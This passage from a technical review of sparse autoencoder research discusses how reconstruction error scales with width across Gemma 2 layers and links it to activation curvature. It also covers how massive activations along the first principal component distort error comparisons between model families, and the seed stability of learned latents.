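B is the floor, and the other term is the reducible error. The exponent α sets how quickly the reducible error falls as the SAE gets wider. With eight times as many latents, 69% of the reducible error remains when α is 0.18 and 90% remains when α is 0.05. Halving it takes about 47 times as many latents when α is 0.18 and about a million times as many when α is 0.05.

At most layers, Gemma Scope has only two widths, and two points can't separate a slow decline from a fast decline towards a floor. Zaher and colleagues therefore set B to zero and fitted a simpler law at every layer, with k for the L0:

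```
ln L = a + b ln M + c ln k + g ln M · ln k
α(k) = −(b + g ln k)
```

They interpolated between SAEs to compare both widths at the same L0. With two widths, α is essentially the slope between them. For example, if the error falls from 0.30 to 0.25 when the width grows eightfold, α is ln(0.30/0.25) / ln 8, or 0.09.

Ignoring the floor makes this effective exponent smaller than the true one. Suppose the reducible error at the smaller width is 0.20 and its true exponent is 0.39, so that an eightfold increase in width lowers it to 0.089:

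| Floor | Total error before | Total error after | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.089 | 0.39 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.239 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.389 | 0.12 |

The reducible error falls at the same rate in every row, but a higher floor makes the SAE appear to gain less from width. Two layers can therefore have different effective exponents just because their floors differ.

### Exponents in Gemma 2

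At an L0 of 50, the effective exponent is high in the earliest layers and falls to a low point near the middle. It peaks again about five-sixths of the way through the model, then falls in the final layers. Zaher and colleagues plot the full profile and give numbers for a few places:

| Place | Effective exponent | Error left after eightfold width |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 5, 12 and 19: highest | 0.23 | 62% |
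| Gemma 2 2B, layers 5, 12 and 19: lowest | 0.12 | 78% |
| Both models, five-sixths of the way through | about 0.15 | 73% |

The same increase in width thus removes 38% of the error at one of these layers and only 22% at another. Layers 5, 12 and 19 are also among the few with enough widths to fit a floor, the error that remains however wide the autoencoder is. When the law includes a floor, the exponents at all three layers lie between 0.38 and 0.40. In this fit, the layers differ mainly in the size of the floor rather than in how fast the rest of the error declines with width.

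The Gemma exponent of about 0.15 is close to the 0.18 that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4 at the same relative depth, but only the GPT-4 exponent comes from a law with a floor. With the floor included, the GPT-4 formula gives an effective exponent of only about 0.10 between 16,384 and 131,072 latents. The similar values are therefore weak evidence that the two models scale alike.

Training budgets also affect these numbers. If the narrow SAEs converged, Gao and colleagues' rule for GPT-4 implies that the wide ones needed about 10 billion tokens for the 2B model and 15 billion for the 9B model, but they were trained on only 8 billion. This would make α too low, especially for the 9B model. At the 9B model's first two layers, the wide SAE had a higher error on web text than the narrow one at an L0 of 50, which the scaling law can't produce with a positive α.

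### Why a curved surface is hard to reconstruct

Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences between layers to the shape the activations form. Activations lie near a manifold, a smooth surface that may bend and have many dimensions, rather than spreading evenly through the space of possible vectors.

The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions one can move in while staying on this surface. A crumpled sheet of paper fills a three-dimensional box but has an intrinsic dimension of 2. The estimate uses the distances from each activation to its two nearest neighbours. On a two-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first, but in twenty dimensions it is only about 4% farther. At the six layers with the most autoencoder widths, the intrinsic dimension was roughly 15 to 26.

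Curvature describes how quickly the surface bends away from a flat approximation. Zaher and colleagues estimated it by fitting one flat subspace to the 30 nearest neighbours of an activation and another to the 200 nearest. Both fit about equally well unless the surface is curved, in which case the larger neighbourhood leaves more variance outside its subspace. They also measured tangent variation, which is how much the best flat approximation rotates between neighbouring activations, and heterogeneity, which is how much the intrinsic dimension varies locally.

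An SAE has trouble with curvature because any fixed set of active latents can produce only points in a flat subspace. Similarly, a straight line can approximate a circle only near the point where it touches it. If the circle has radius 1, the line misses it by about 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 along the circle and by about 0.02 at 0.2, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the gap.

More latents allow smaller patches, each with its own flat approximation. Halving the patch size divides the gap by four, but covering a d-dimensional surface then takes about 2^d times as many patches, or about 33,000 times as many for d = 15. This is one reason to expect slower gains from width when the intrinsic dimension is high.

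A higher L0 would also help, because more active latents can cover the directions in which the surface bends. A surface with d dimensions can bend in up to d(d + 1)/2 further directions. Covering the surface and its main bends can therefore take up to 135 directions for d = 15 and 377 for d = 26, well above an L0 of 50.

### Predicting the exponent from geometry

To test this explanation, Zaher and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predicted each layer's effective exponent from its geometry. They measured the geometry on different documents from the ones they used for the error. The table gives R², the share of the variation between layers that a regression explains, both on all layers and on layers left out of the fit one at a time:

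| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, left out | 9B, all layers | 9B, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Tangent variation | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Curvature predicts the exponent best in both models, and layers with more curvature gain less from width. The other measures add little because all four change together across layers. Curvature and tangent variation have a correlation of 0.98, so the data can't show which of the two matters.

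Leaving out one layer at a time is a weak test, because neighbouring layers are so similar. Zaher and colleagues therefore divided each model into four blocks of adjacent layers, held out one block at a time, and also dropped the layer on each side of it. They compared geometry with smooth curves in depth. A negative R² means that a prediction was worse than always guessing the average exponent:

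| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve in depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Quartic curve in depth | 0.94 | −17.70 | 0.97 | −9.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The geometric measures clearly do better in this comparison, but the test is biased towards them. A polynomial fitted to some layers can be very inaccurate outside the range of those layers, which is why the quartic does so badly. The geometric measures are taken from the held-out layers themselves. Any other property that varied similarly with depth would have the same advantage, but the comparison did not include one, such as the offset ratio γ or the effective rank.

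Depth and geometry overlap closely. After Zaher and colleagues removed a flexible curve in depth from the exponents, only 1.5% of the variation was left in the 2B model and 0.8% in the 9B model, and geometry could not predict this remainder. The regressions show that curvature is a good indicator of where width helps least, but they don't establish that curvature is the cause.

Incomplete training could explain some of the correlation. If SAEs converge more slowly on layers with complicated geometry, the wide SAEs there would be further from their best error, and α would be too low at those layers.

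### A controlled test on 150 synthetic surfaces

Synthetic data let Zaher and colleagues vary dimension and curvature separately and train every width under the same rule. They built 150 surfaces in a space of 128 dimensions:

1. Choose an intrinsic dimension from 4 to 16 and place points evenly in a flat region of that dimension.
2. Bend the region by adding smooth waves in random directions. The size of the waves sets the curvature, and 13 surfaces had no waves.
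3. Train TopK SAEs with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents on fresh points until the error stops improving or training reaches 20,000 steps.

The regressions covered 113 surfaces. They excluded flat surfaces, which SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly, and also surfaces with six or fewer dimensions, because 32 active latents can cover both such a surface and its main bends. Intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, while curvature alone explained 9%. For the error at the largest width, curvature explained 51% of the variation and intrinsic dimension 23%.

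This is the best evidence that geometry can cause differences in scaling, since nothing else varied between the surfaces. It also suggests why curvature predicts the Gemma exponents so well even though it hardly affects the underlying rate. Curvature raises the error that remains at large widths, which lowers the effective exponent.

The synthetic data are much simpler than a language model's activations, though. Each dataset is a single smooth surface, with no sparse features that appear on only some tokens. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not how much of the difference between Gemma's layers it explains.

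### Evidence for a floor

Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor only at the six layers with at least three usable widths, which are layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. In each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. With three layers per model, a random order would match in both models one time in 36, so they reasonably call this evidence suggestive.

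These floors are less certain because the widest SAEs may be undertrained. Those with about a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of the 60 billion that the GPT-4 rule implies. Undertraining raises the error of wide SAEs, so the curve flattens early and the fitted floor comes out too high. Zaher and colleagues dropped 19 of 212 data points whose pattern didn't fit the law, mostly at the two largest widths, but this wouldn't remove a smaller bias in the points they kept.

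Their theoretical case for a permanent floor is also weaker than their case for slow improvement. They argue in an appendix that at a low L0, curvature leaves an error that even infinitely many latents can't remove. But this is contradicted by Gao and colleagues' example of an infinitely wide dictionary that reconstructs everything with one active latent per token. Any permanent floor must come from something else, such as the encoder's limited ability to pick the right latent. The paper's more careful conclusion is only that width reduces this error slowly over the range researchers can train.

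### Transfer between the two models

If geometry determines the gain from width, a regression fitted on one model should work on another. Zaher and colleagues fitted a regression on the 2B model and applied it unchanged to the 9B model, using only curvature. It explained 92% of the variation between the 9B layers, compared with 93% for a regression fitted on those layers. A regression fitted on the 9B model explained 97% of the variation between the 2B layers, compared with 98% for one fitted on the 2B layers.

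This is a strong result for two models that differ in depth, activation dimension and pair of SAE widths. A researcher could estimate which layers of one model will gain most from a wider dictionary before training any SAEs on it. But both models belong to the Gemma 2 family, and the same team trained both sets of SAEs with the same recipe. Nobody has yet tested the formula on Llama or Qwen, on TopK SAEs, or at the attention and MLP sites.

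### Feature manifolds and wasted latents

A low exponent could also result from how an SAE divides its latents among features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies features that vary along several dimensions, such as a cyclic concept arranged on a circle. In its toy example, the SAE's loss kept falling slightly as more latents covered a circle, each active on a shorter arc. A real SAE might likewise use many latents on a common feature and have fewer left for rare ones.

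Their model ranks features from most to least common. The frequency of feature i is proportional to i^−(1+s), and giving it m latents lowers its loss in proportion to m^−t. The SAE puts each additional latent where it lowers the total loss most, which leads to two outcomes:

| | Total loss falls as | Features with at least one latent grow as |
|---|---|---|
| s smaller than t | M^−s | M |
| t smaller than s | M^−t | M^((1+t)/(1+s)) |

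When t is smaller, common features take up most of the new latents. With s = 0.5 and t = 0.05, for example, an SAE with eight times as many latents covers only about 4.3 times as many features. In a simulation where one very common feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the features. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured t at about 0.05, low enough for it to happen. When the distance from the centre also varied, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic, because features usually vary in strength.

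The second finding agrees with Zaher and colleagues' results on flat surfaces. A sphere whose radius varies fills a flat region, and two latents for each dimension, one per sign, can reconstruct any point in it. A hollow sphere has only its curved surface, so an SAE can always reduce its error a little by using more latents to cover that surface more finely.

Michaud and colleagues could not establish which case applies to language models. They estimated s at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly firing frequencies decline across the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs. That estimate doesn't follow from their formula, in which a positive s gives a slope steeper than −1, because the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74. They also looked for crowded latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found few with decoder directions almost identical to their nearest neighbour's. In the one SAE they examined closely,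 the nearest neighbour of each of these latents was dead, so the pair wasn't dividing up a surface.

The two accounts make different predictions about layers. If s is smaller than t, a layer's exponent depends on how common its features are, and curvature might predict the exponent only because both change with depth. If t is smaller, layers with low exponents should have many latents packed into nearly the same directions. Repeating the nearest-neighbour check at every layer would test this, though the result may also depend on L0. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) associates this kind of covering with a low k in synthetic mixtures of spheres, tori and other shapes.

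## Massive activations and comparisons between model families, 2025 to 2026

Curvature predicted the gain from width in both Gemma 2 models, but these belong to one family. Comparing Gemma with Llama, Qwen or Pythia requires a score that is comparable across families, and FVU often isn't. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models with a single recipe. Their Gemma 2 9B SAE had 180 times the reported error of their Qwen-2.5-7B SAE, but the Gemma SAE was more accurate outside PC1. A few very large activations cause this discrepancy.

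### How a few tokens dominate the variance

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream, at a few token positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these values can be almost independent of the text and that they draw attention to their tokens, which are called attention sinks. Early MLPs write the large values, and later layers depend on them. When Delisle and Tan replaced the component along the first principal component (PC1) in the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B with its average, the model's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same for a random direction barely changed the loss.

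A few tokens can dominate the variance because variance depends on squared distance from the mean. Suppose ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and one token in 100 has an extra component of length 50 in a fixed direction. That component has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25, so its direction accounts for 96% of the total variance and becomes the first principal component (PC1).

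Real models resemble this example. At the middle layer, PC1's share of the variance was 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 96.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 96.4% in Pythia-1.4B, 78.1% in Gemma 2 2B and 70.0% in Gemma 2 9B. Delisle and Tan measured this on Wikipedia text cut into pieces of at most 128 tokens, and the length of the pieces matters.

### From reported error to error outside PC1

PC1 is perpendicular to all the other principal components, so the squared error splits into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then:

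```
FVU = w · (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) · (FVU outside PC1)
```

The first term is close to zero, because an error along PC1 would be so costly that SAEs make almost none. This leaves:

```
FVU outside PC1 / reported FVU  ≈  1 / (1 − w)
```

For GPT-2, w is 0.97 and the ratio is about 33, so a reported error of 0.4% means about 13% of the variance outside PC1 is unexplained. The measured values were 0.44% and 14.1%. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models where Delisle and Tan checked it.

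Each SAE in the table below has k = 64 and four latents for each dimension of the residual stream:

| Model | PC1's share | Reported FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
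| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Reported FVU varies by a factor of 180 between these models, but FVU outside PC1 varies by only 2.3. The reported figures mostly follow PC1's share of the variance. They also rank the models differently from delta loss, since Qwen has the lowest reported FVU but the third-highest delta loss.

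After the correction, FVU outside PC1 rises with model size across the three Pythia models, from 14.9% to 28.4%, a trend that the reported figures don't show. The increase is expected given Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models need more latents to reach the same error at a fixed k.

### PC1 at other layers

PC1's share changes so much with depth that it can distort comparisons within one model too. In Pythia-160M it follows the arrival of the massive activations in the early layers:

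| Pythia-160M layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1's share | 10% | 21% | 59% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 87% | 78% | 45% | 64% |

In untrained copies of the model, PC1's share of the variance was about 4% to 5% at every layer, so training creates the dominant direction. If an SAE left 15% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained at both layer 0 and layer 4, its reported FVU would be 13.5% at layer 0 and 1.0% at layer 4.

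Delisle and Tan found the same late drop in Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 carries 94% of the variance at layer 3, 93% at layer 12 and 11% at layer 23, the last layer. In Qwen3-8B the share is 99.7% at layer 7, 99.1% at layer 18 and 75% at layer 30. A share measured at a middle layer therefore doesn't represent the whole model.

### The first token, special markers and text length

Many SAE studies leave out the first token of each text. That removes the problem in some models and hardly changes it in others:

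| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | Without the first token | Also without special markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Llama's massive activations occur mainly on the start marker, a special token that the tokenizer adds at the beginning of the text. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without this marker, PC1 still carried 91% of the variance after they dropped the first token. Removing the marker had the opposite effect in Gemma 2 2B, lowering PC1's share to 9%. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree because only one of them added the marker.

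An intervention divided the models in a similar way. Replacing PC1 with its average for the same token position left the loss of GPT-2, Llama and Gemma 2 2B almost unchanged, so in those models PC1 mostly encodes whether a token comes first. The same replacement raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

Text length matters because a fixed number of massive tokens per text makes up a smaller share of a longer one. Delisle and Tan tested this with a released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M:

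| Length of text, in tokens | PC1's share | Reported FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 67% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The same SAE's reported error is five times as high on the longest texts as on the shortest, even though it performs slightly better outside PC1 on the longer texts. Two papers could therefore report errors that differ this much only because they split their text differently.

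### The released suites

The middle-layer SAEs described so far used one training recipe with short texts, and the released suites prepare activations differently. Delisle and Tan evaluated SAEs from several suites on the same Wikipedia text. The median ratio of FVU outside PC1 to reported FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It was 1.49 for the Pythia SAE and 2.1 for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, all from Gemma 3 1B.

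OpenAI's low ratio comes from Gao and colleagues' normalisation, which gives every token equal weight. The ratio for the same GPT-2 SAE is 10.9 when measured on the original activations.

The medians hide larger effects at middle layers:

| SAE | L0 | Reported FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, 65,536 latents | 38 | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, 65,536 latents | 74 | 17.7% | 22.0% |
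| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13, 65,536 latents | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9, 131,072 latents | 49 | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21, 131,072 latents | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 35, 131,072 latents | 51 | 22.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16, 131,072 latents | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |

Outside PC1, the Gemma 3 SAE's error falls between those of the two Gemma 2 2B SAEs, as does its L0. Its reported FVU is far lower than either of theirs only because that measure includes PC1.

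The correction also changes which layer of Gemma 2 9B has the highest error. The reported error is about the same at layers 9 and 21 and highest at layer 35, but the error outside PC1 is highest at layer 21.

Qwen Scope SAEs need more care to evaluate because the Qwen Team removed activations with extreme norms during training but did not state the cutoff. On unfiltered text, the layer 18 SAE for Qwen3-8B with k = 50 has a reported FVU of 22.5%, but its error outside PC1 is more than 20 times the variance there because the SAE was not trained on the extreme tokens. After Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose norm was more than five times the median, reported FVU rose to 32.9% and FVU outside PC1 fell to 33.7%. The unfiltered FVU of these SAEs is therefore not a good measure of how well they reconstruct either ordinary or extreme tokens.

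### Why each run rebuilds PC1 from different latents

Massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. Two SAEs trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical setups usually learn partly different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only about 30% of latents recurred between runs on Llama 3 8B. It also found that TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than SAEs with an L1 penalty at similar sparsity.

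Delisle and Tan found that in models with a dominant PC1, the latents that matter most to the language model recur less reliably across runs than latents overall. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, and counted a latent as recurring if another run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, 47% of all latents recurred, but only 5.5% of the top 50 did.

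To see why, suppose an activation consists only of an amount a along PC1, whose direction is v. One latent pointing along v can reproduce it. So can two latents that each point partly along v and partly in opposite directions along some perpendicular direction u:

```
d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u
d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u
```

If each latent has the value a / (2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly a·v. This works for any u perpendicular to v and any angle θ below 90°, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it does not favor one of these pairs over another. Different seeds produce different u.

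The same cancellation makes such latents look important. Removing one of the pair leaves an error of a² / (4 cos² θ), because its partner's component along u no longer cancels. At θ = 80° this is 8.3a², while removing both latents leaves an error of only a². Delisle and Tan checked this on four models by deleting only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss.

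They call these partly aligned latents tiles. Each dictionary has 38 to 106 tiles, and at most 2.6% of them recur. Five of the ten dictionaries also contain one or two latents that point mostly along PC1, and these recur in every run.

An L1 penalty should favour a single latent aligned with the activation, because two latents each 60° away from an activation of size a need values that add up to 2a instead of a. With an L1 penalty and ReLU, at least 95% of the top 50 latents recurred in each of the eight models tested. With TopK, the figure was 6% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma 2 9B. So most of this apparent difference between families depends on the SAE's loss.

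The simple argument is incomplete, though. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6% to 95% with less than a 1% change in L0 or error, but the number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to about 1,300. The penalty mostly made different runs learn the same tiles rather than replacing the tiles with one latent.

### Training with PC1 removed

The remedy that Delisle and Tan propose leaves PC1 to a separate calculation. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the language model. This costs one extra number per token. Each cell shows the result of ordinary training, then the result with PC1 removed:

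| Model | Top 50 that recur | All latents that recur | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73% | 47% → 44% | 14.1% → 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% → 92% | 63% → 59% | 22.7% → 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% → 95% | 66% → 68% | 25.5% → 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% → 99.5% | 48% → 61% | 33.0% → 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87% → 94% | 58% → 62% | 20.8% → 20.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% → 95% | 58% → 61% | 21.7% → 21.5% |

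Qwen-2.5-7B gains far more accuracy than the other models. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, an ordinary SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with the first principal component (PC1) when a token has a massive activation. On ordinary tokens, the GPT-2 and Pythia SAEs use only one to three such latents, but the Qwen SAE uses about 27. Over 40% of the Qwen SAE's active latents are therefore partly aligned with PC1 on nearly every token.

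Removing PC1 lowered Qwen's error to that of Gemma 2 9B, which has the same activation dimension and number of latents. Before the change, Qwen's error outside PC1 was 50% larger than Gemma's. At this layer and sparsity, the gap seems to come from how TopK handles PC1 rather than from Qwen's other activations being harder to reconstruct. Delta loss on Qwen also fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065.

Across the whole dictionary, recurrence fell slightly in GPT-2 and Pythia, so removing PC1 did not reliably make the dictionary more reproducible. The accuracy of classifiers that used 20 latents to sort texts by topic, sentiment or emotion changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model. The effect of removing PC1 also depends on depth. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 is weak, 96% of the top 50 latents already recurred under ordinary training, and removing PC1 brought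 no improvement.

Researchers can leave the partly aligned latents out of the ranking for an existing SAE. Delisle and Tan tested this by editing five of the top 50 latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are". The edits worked in 65% of cases on Gemma 2 2B and never on Pythia-1.4B. When the partly aligned latents were left out, the rate rose to 32% on Pythia-1.4B and did not change on Gemma, so about half the gap had come from choosing the wrong latents. The rate stayed at zero on Pythia-160M.

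Whitening raised reported FVU in all four models tested, but FVU outside PC1 fell in three of them and rose only slightly in the fourth, Gemma 2 2B. Some of the explained variance lost in earlier whitening experiments may therefore have been along PC1.

### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Tiles can't explain most seed dependence, because they make up only about 1% of the live latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the whole dictionary in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, and estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in another run. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

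As a group, the unstable latents occupied a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and the subspace from one run also fitted the unstable latents of other runs well, so they were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 features reappeared almost every time, but those for features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently from run to run, much as they do with the space around PC1. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all of them in GPT-2.

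Gerasimov and colleagues found that hiding a random sample of stable latents harmed reconstruction and prediction much more than hiding a random sample of unstable ones four times as large. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's account, despite the apparent conflict, because random samples would rarely include many of the few most damaging latents. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence across the whole dictionary. The relationship reverses only at the top of the importance ranking, and on GPT-2 the reversal had disappeared by the top 300.

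Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement at three layers of three models:

| Model | Layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
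| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

In the narrower SAEs, instability falls with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B but levels off in Pythia-160M. Gemma has the fewest unstable latents at both widths. At equal widths, GPT-2's SAEs have three times the expansion factor of Gemma's, but this doesn't explain the gap. Gemma's wider SAE at layer 12 has a larger expansion factor than GPT-2's narrower SAE at layer 7 (28 versus 21), yet fewer of its latents are unstable (2.4% versus 8.0%). The jump to 46.8% unstable latents in Pythia-160M is so far unexplained, and width may not affect stability in the same way in every model.

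Longer training didn't remove the unstable latents. On GPT-2, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Lowering k from 64 to 32 reduced the share from 9.8% to 5.3% but increased the reconstruction error.

### Predicting stability in another family

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict them from a single run. They fitted a classifier to six statistics for each latent in SAEs at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, including its firing frequency, its average value, and how much the error grows when it is removed. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

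Latents in crowded regions recurred more often across runs. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because each run could divide a crowded region differently, as Gerasimov and colleagues' account might suggest. A latent in a crowded region could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching the wrong neighbour, but stable latents and their matches mostly fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

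The table shows how well the Pythia-70M classifier worked on other models without refitting, using the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The first column of results keeps the means and standard deviations from Pythia-70M, and the next recalculates them for the new model:

| Model | Pythia-70M scaling | New model's scaling | Classifier fitted to the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 |
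| Pythia-410M | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 |

Within the Pythia family, the classifier transfers with almost no loss of accuracy. On GPT-2 with the old scaling, it does worse than chance because one of the six statistics, the increase in error when the latent is removed, varies 142 times as much there and outweighs the others. Rescaling recovers most of the accuracy and requires no new stability labels. Lim and colleagues kept the first token, whose norm is 34 times the median in GPT-2 and 9 times in Pythia-70M, and they suspect this contributes to the difference in scale. They did not test the classifier without that token.

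Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable on Pythia-70M at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256, where most latents were dead. Even among the live latents at k = 256, only about 16% were stable. These shares aren't comparable with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, because Lim and colleagues checked each latent against only two other runs. A latent that reappears 80% of the time has a 64% chance of matching in both runs and counting as stable, but it would almost never pass Gerasimov and colleagues' 95% threshold over 95 other runs.

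### Which differences between families could be measurement effects

Lawson and colleagues' table of multi-layer SAEs is the comparison most open to doubt. FVU was about 0.10 for the Pythia models, 0.21 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 for Llama 3.2 3B. If PC1 accounted for two thirds of the variance in Pythia and almost none in Llama, the two would have the same FVU outside PC1. Nobody has measured PC1's share for those runs, so this is only a possibility. A difference in PC1's share can't explain the gap in delta loss between Gemma (1.48) and Llama (0.35), because delta loss doesn't weight directions by their variance.

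At the middle layer, part of the gap between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope comes from how error is measured. The reported FVU of the Gemma 2 9B SAE at layer 21 is 55% of that of the Llama SAE at layer 16, but the figure rises to 84% when PC1 is excluded. Sparsity could explain much of the remaining gap. Delisle and Tan measured an L0 of 58 for the Gemma SAE and 35 for the Llama SAE, although He and colleagues had set the Llama SAE's threshold to give an L0 of 50 on their own training text.

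Gao and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 series models is less vulnerable to this effect, because their normalisation nearly removes it on GPT-2. In the Gemma 2 models, PC1 is strongest near the middle layers, where the error already peaks. Correcting for PC1 would probably make that peak higher.

Dead-latent counts and absorption rates don't divide by the variance, so PC1 can't inflate or hide them in this way. This leaves intact the findings that Llama's attention outputs have a high share of dead latents and that absorption differs across Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Massive activations can still affect the number of dead latents during training, by pulling the mean away from typical tokens or by taking up the active latents that TopK allows. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing PC1 raised the number of latents that fired on at least about one token in 1,000 from 5,098 to 7,638.

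## Why sparsity and width settings must be chosen again for each layer and model

Leaving PC1 out of the error makes layers easier to compare, but they still need different settings. Delisle and Tan evaluated two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. The one with an L0 of 38 left 23.8% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and the one with an L0 of 76 left 19.7%. At layer 12, SAEs with four times as many latents left 26.5% at an L0 of 38 and 22.0% at 74. Interpolating between these last two figures suggests that layer 12 would need an L0 of about 56 to match layer 6's error at 38, even with the wider dictionary.

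Layers differ in how large their activations are, how many features are active at once, and how much additional latents help. Each of these differences affects a separate setting.

### Activation size and the sparsity coefficient

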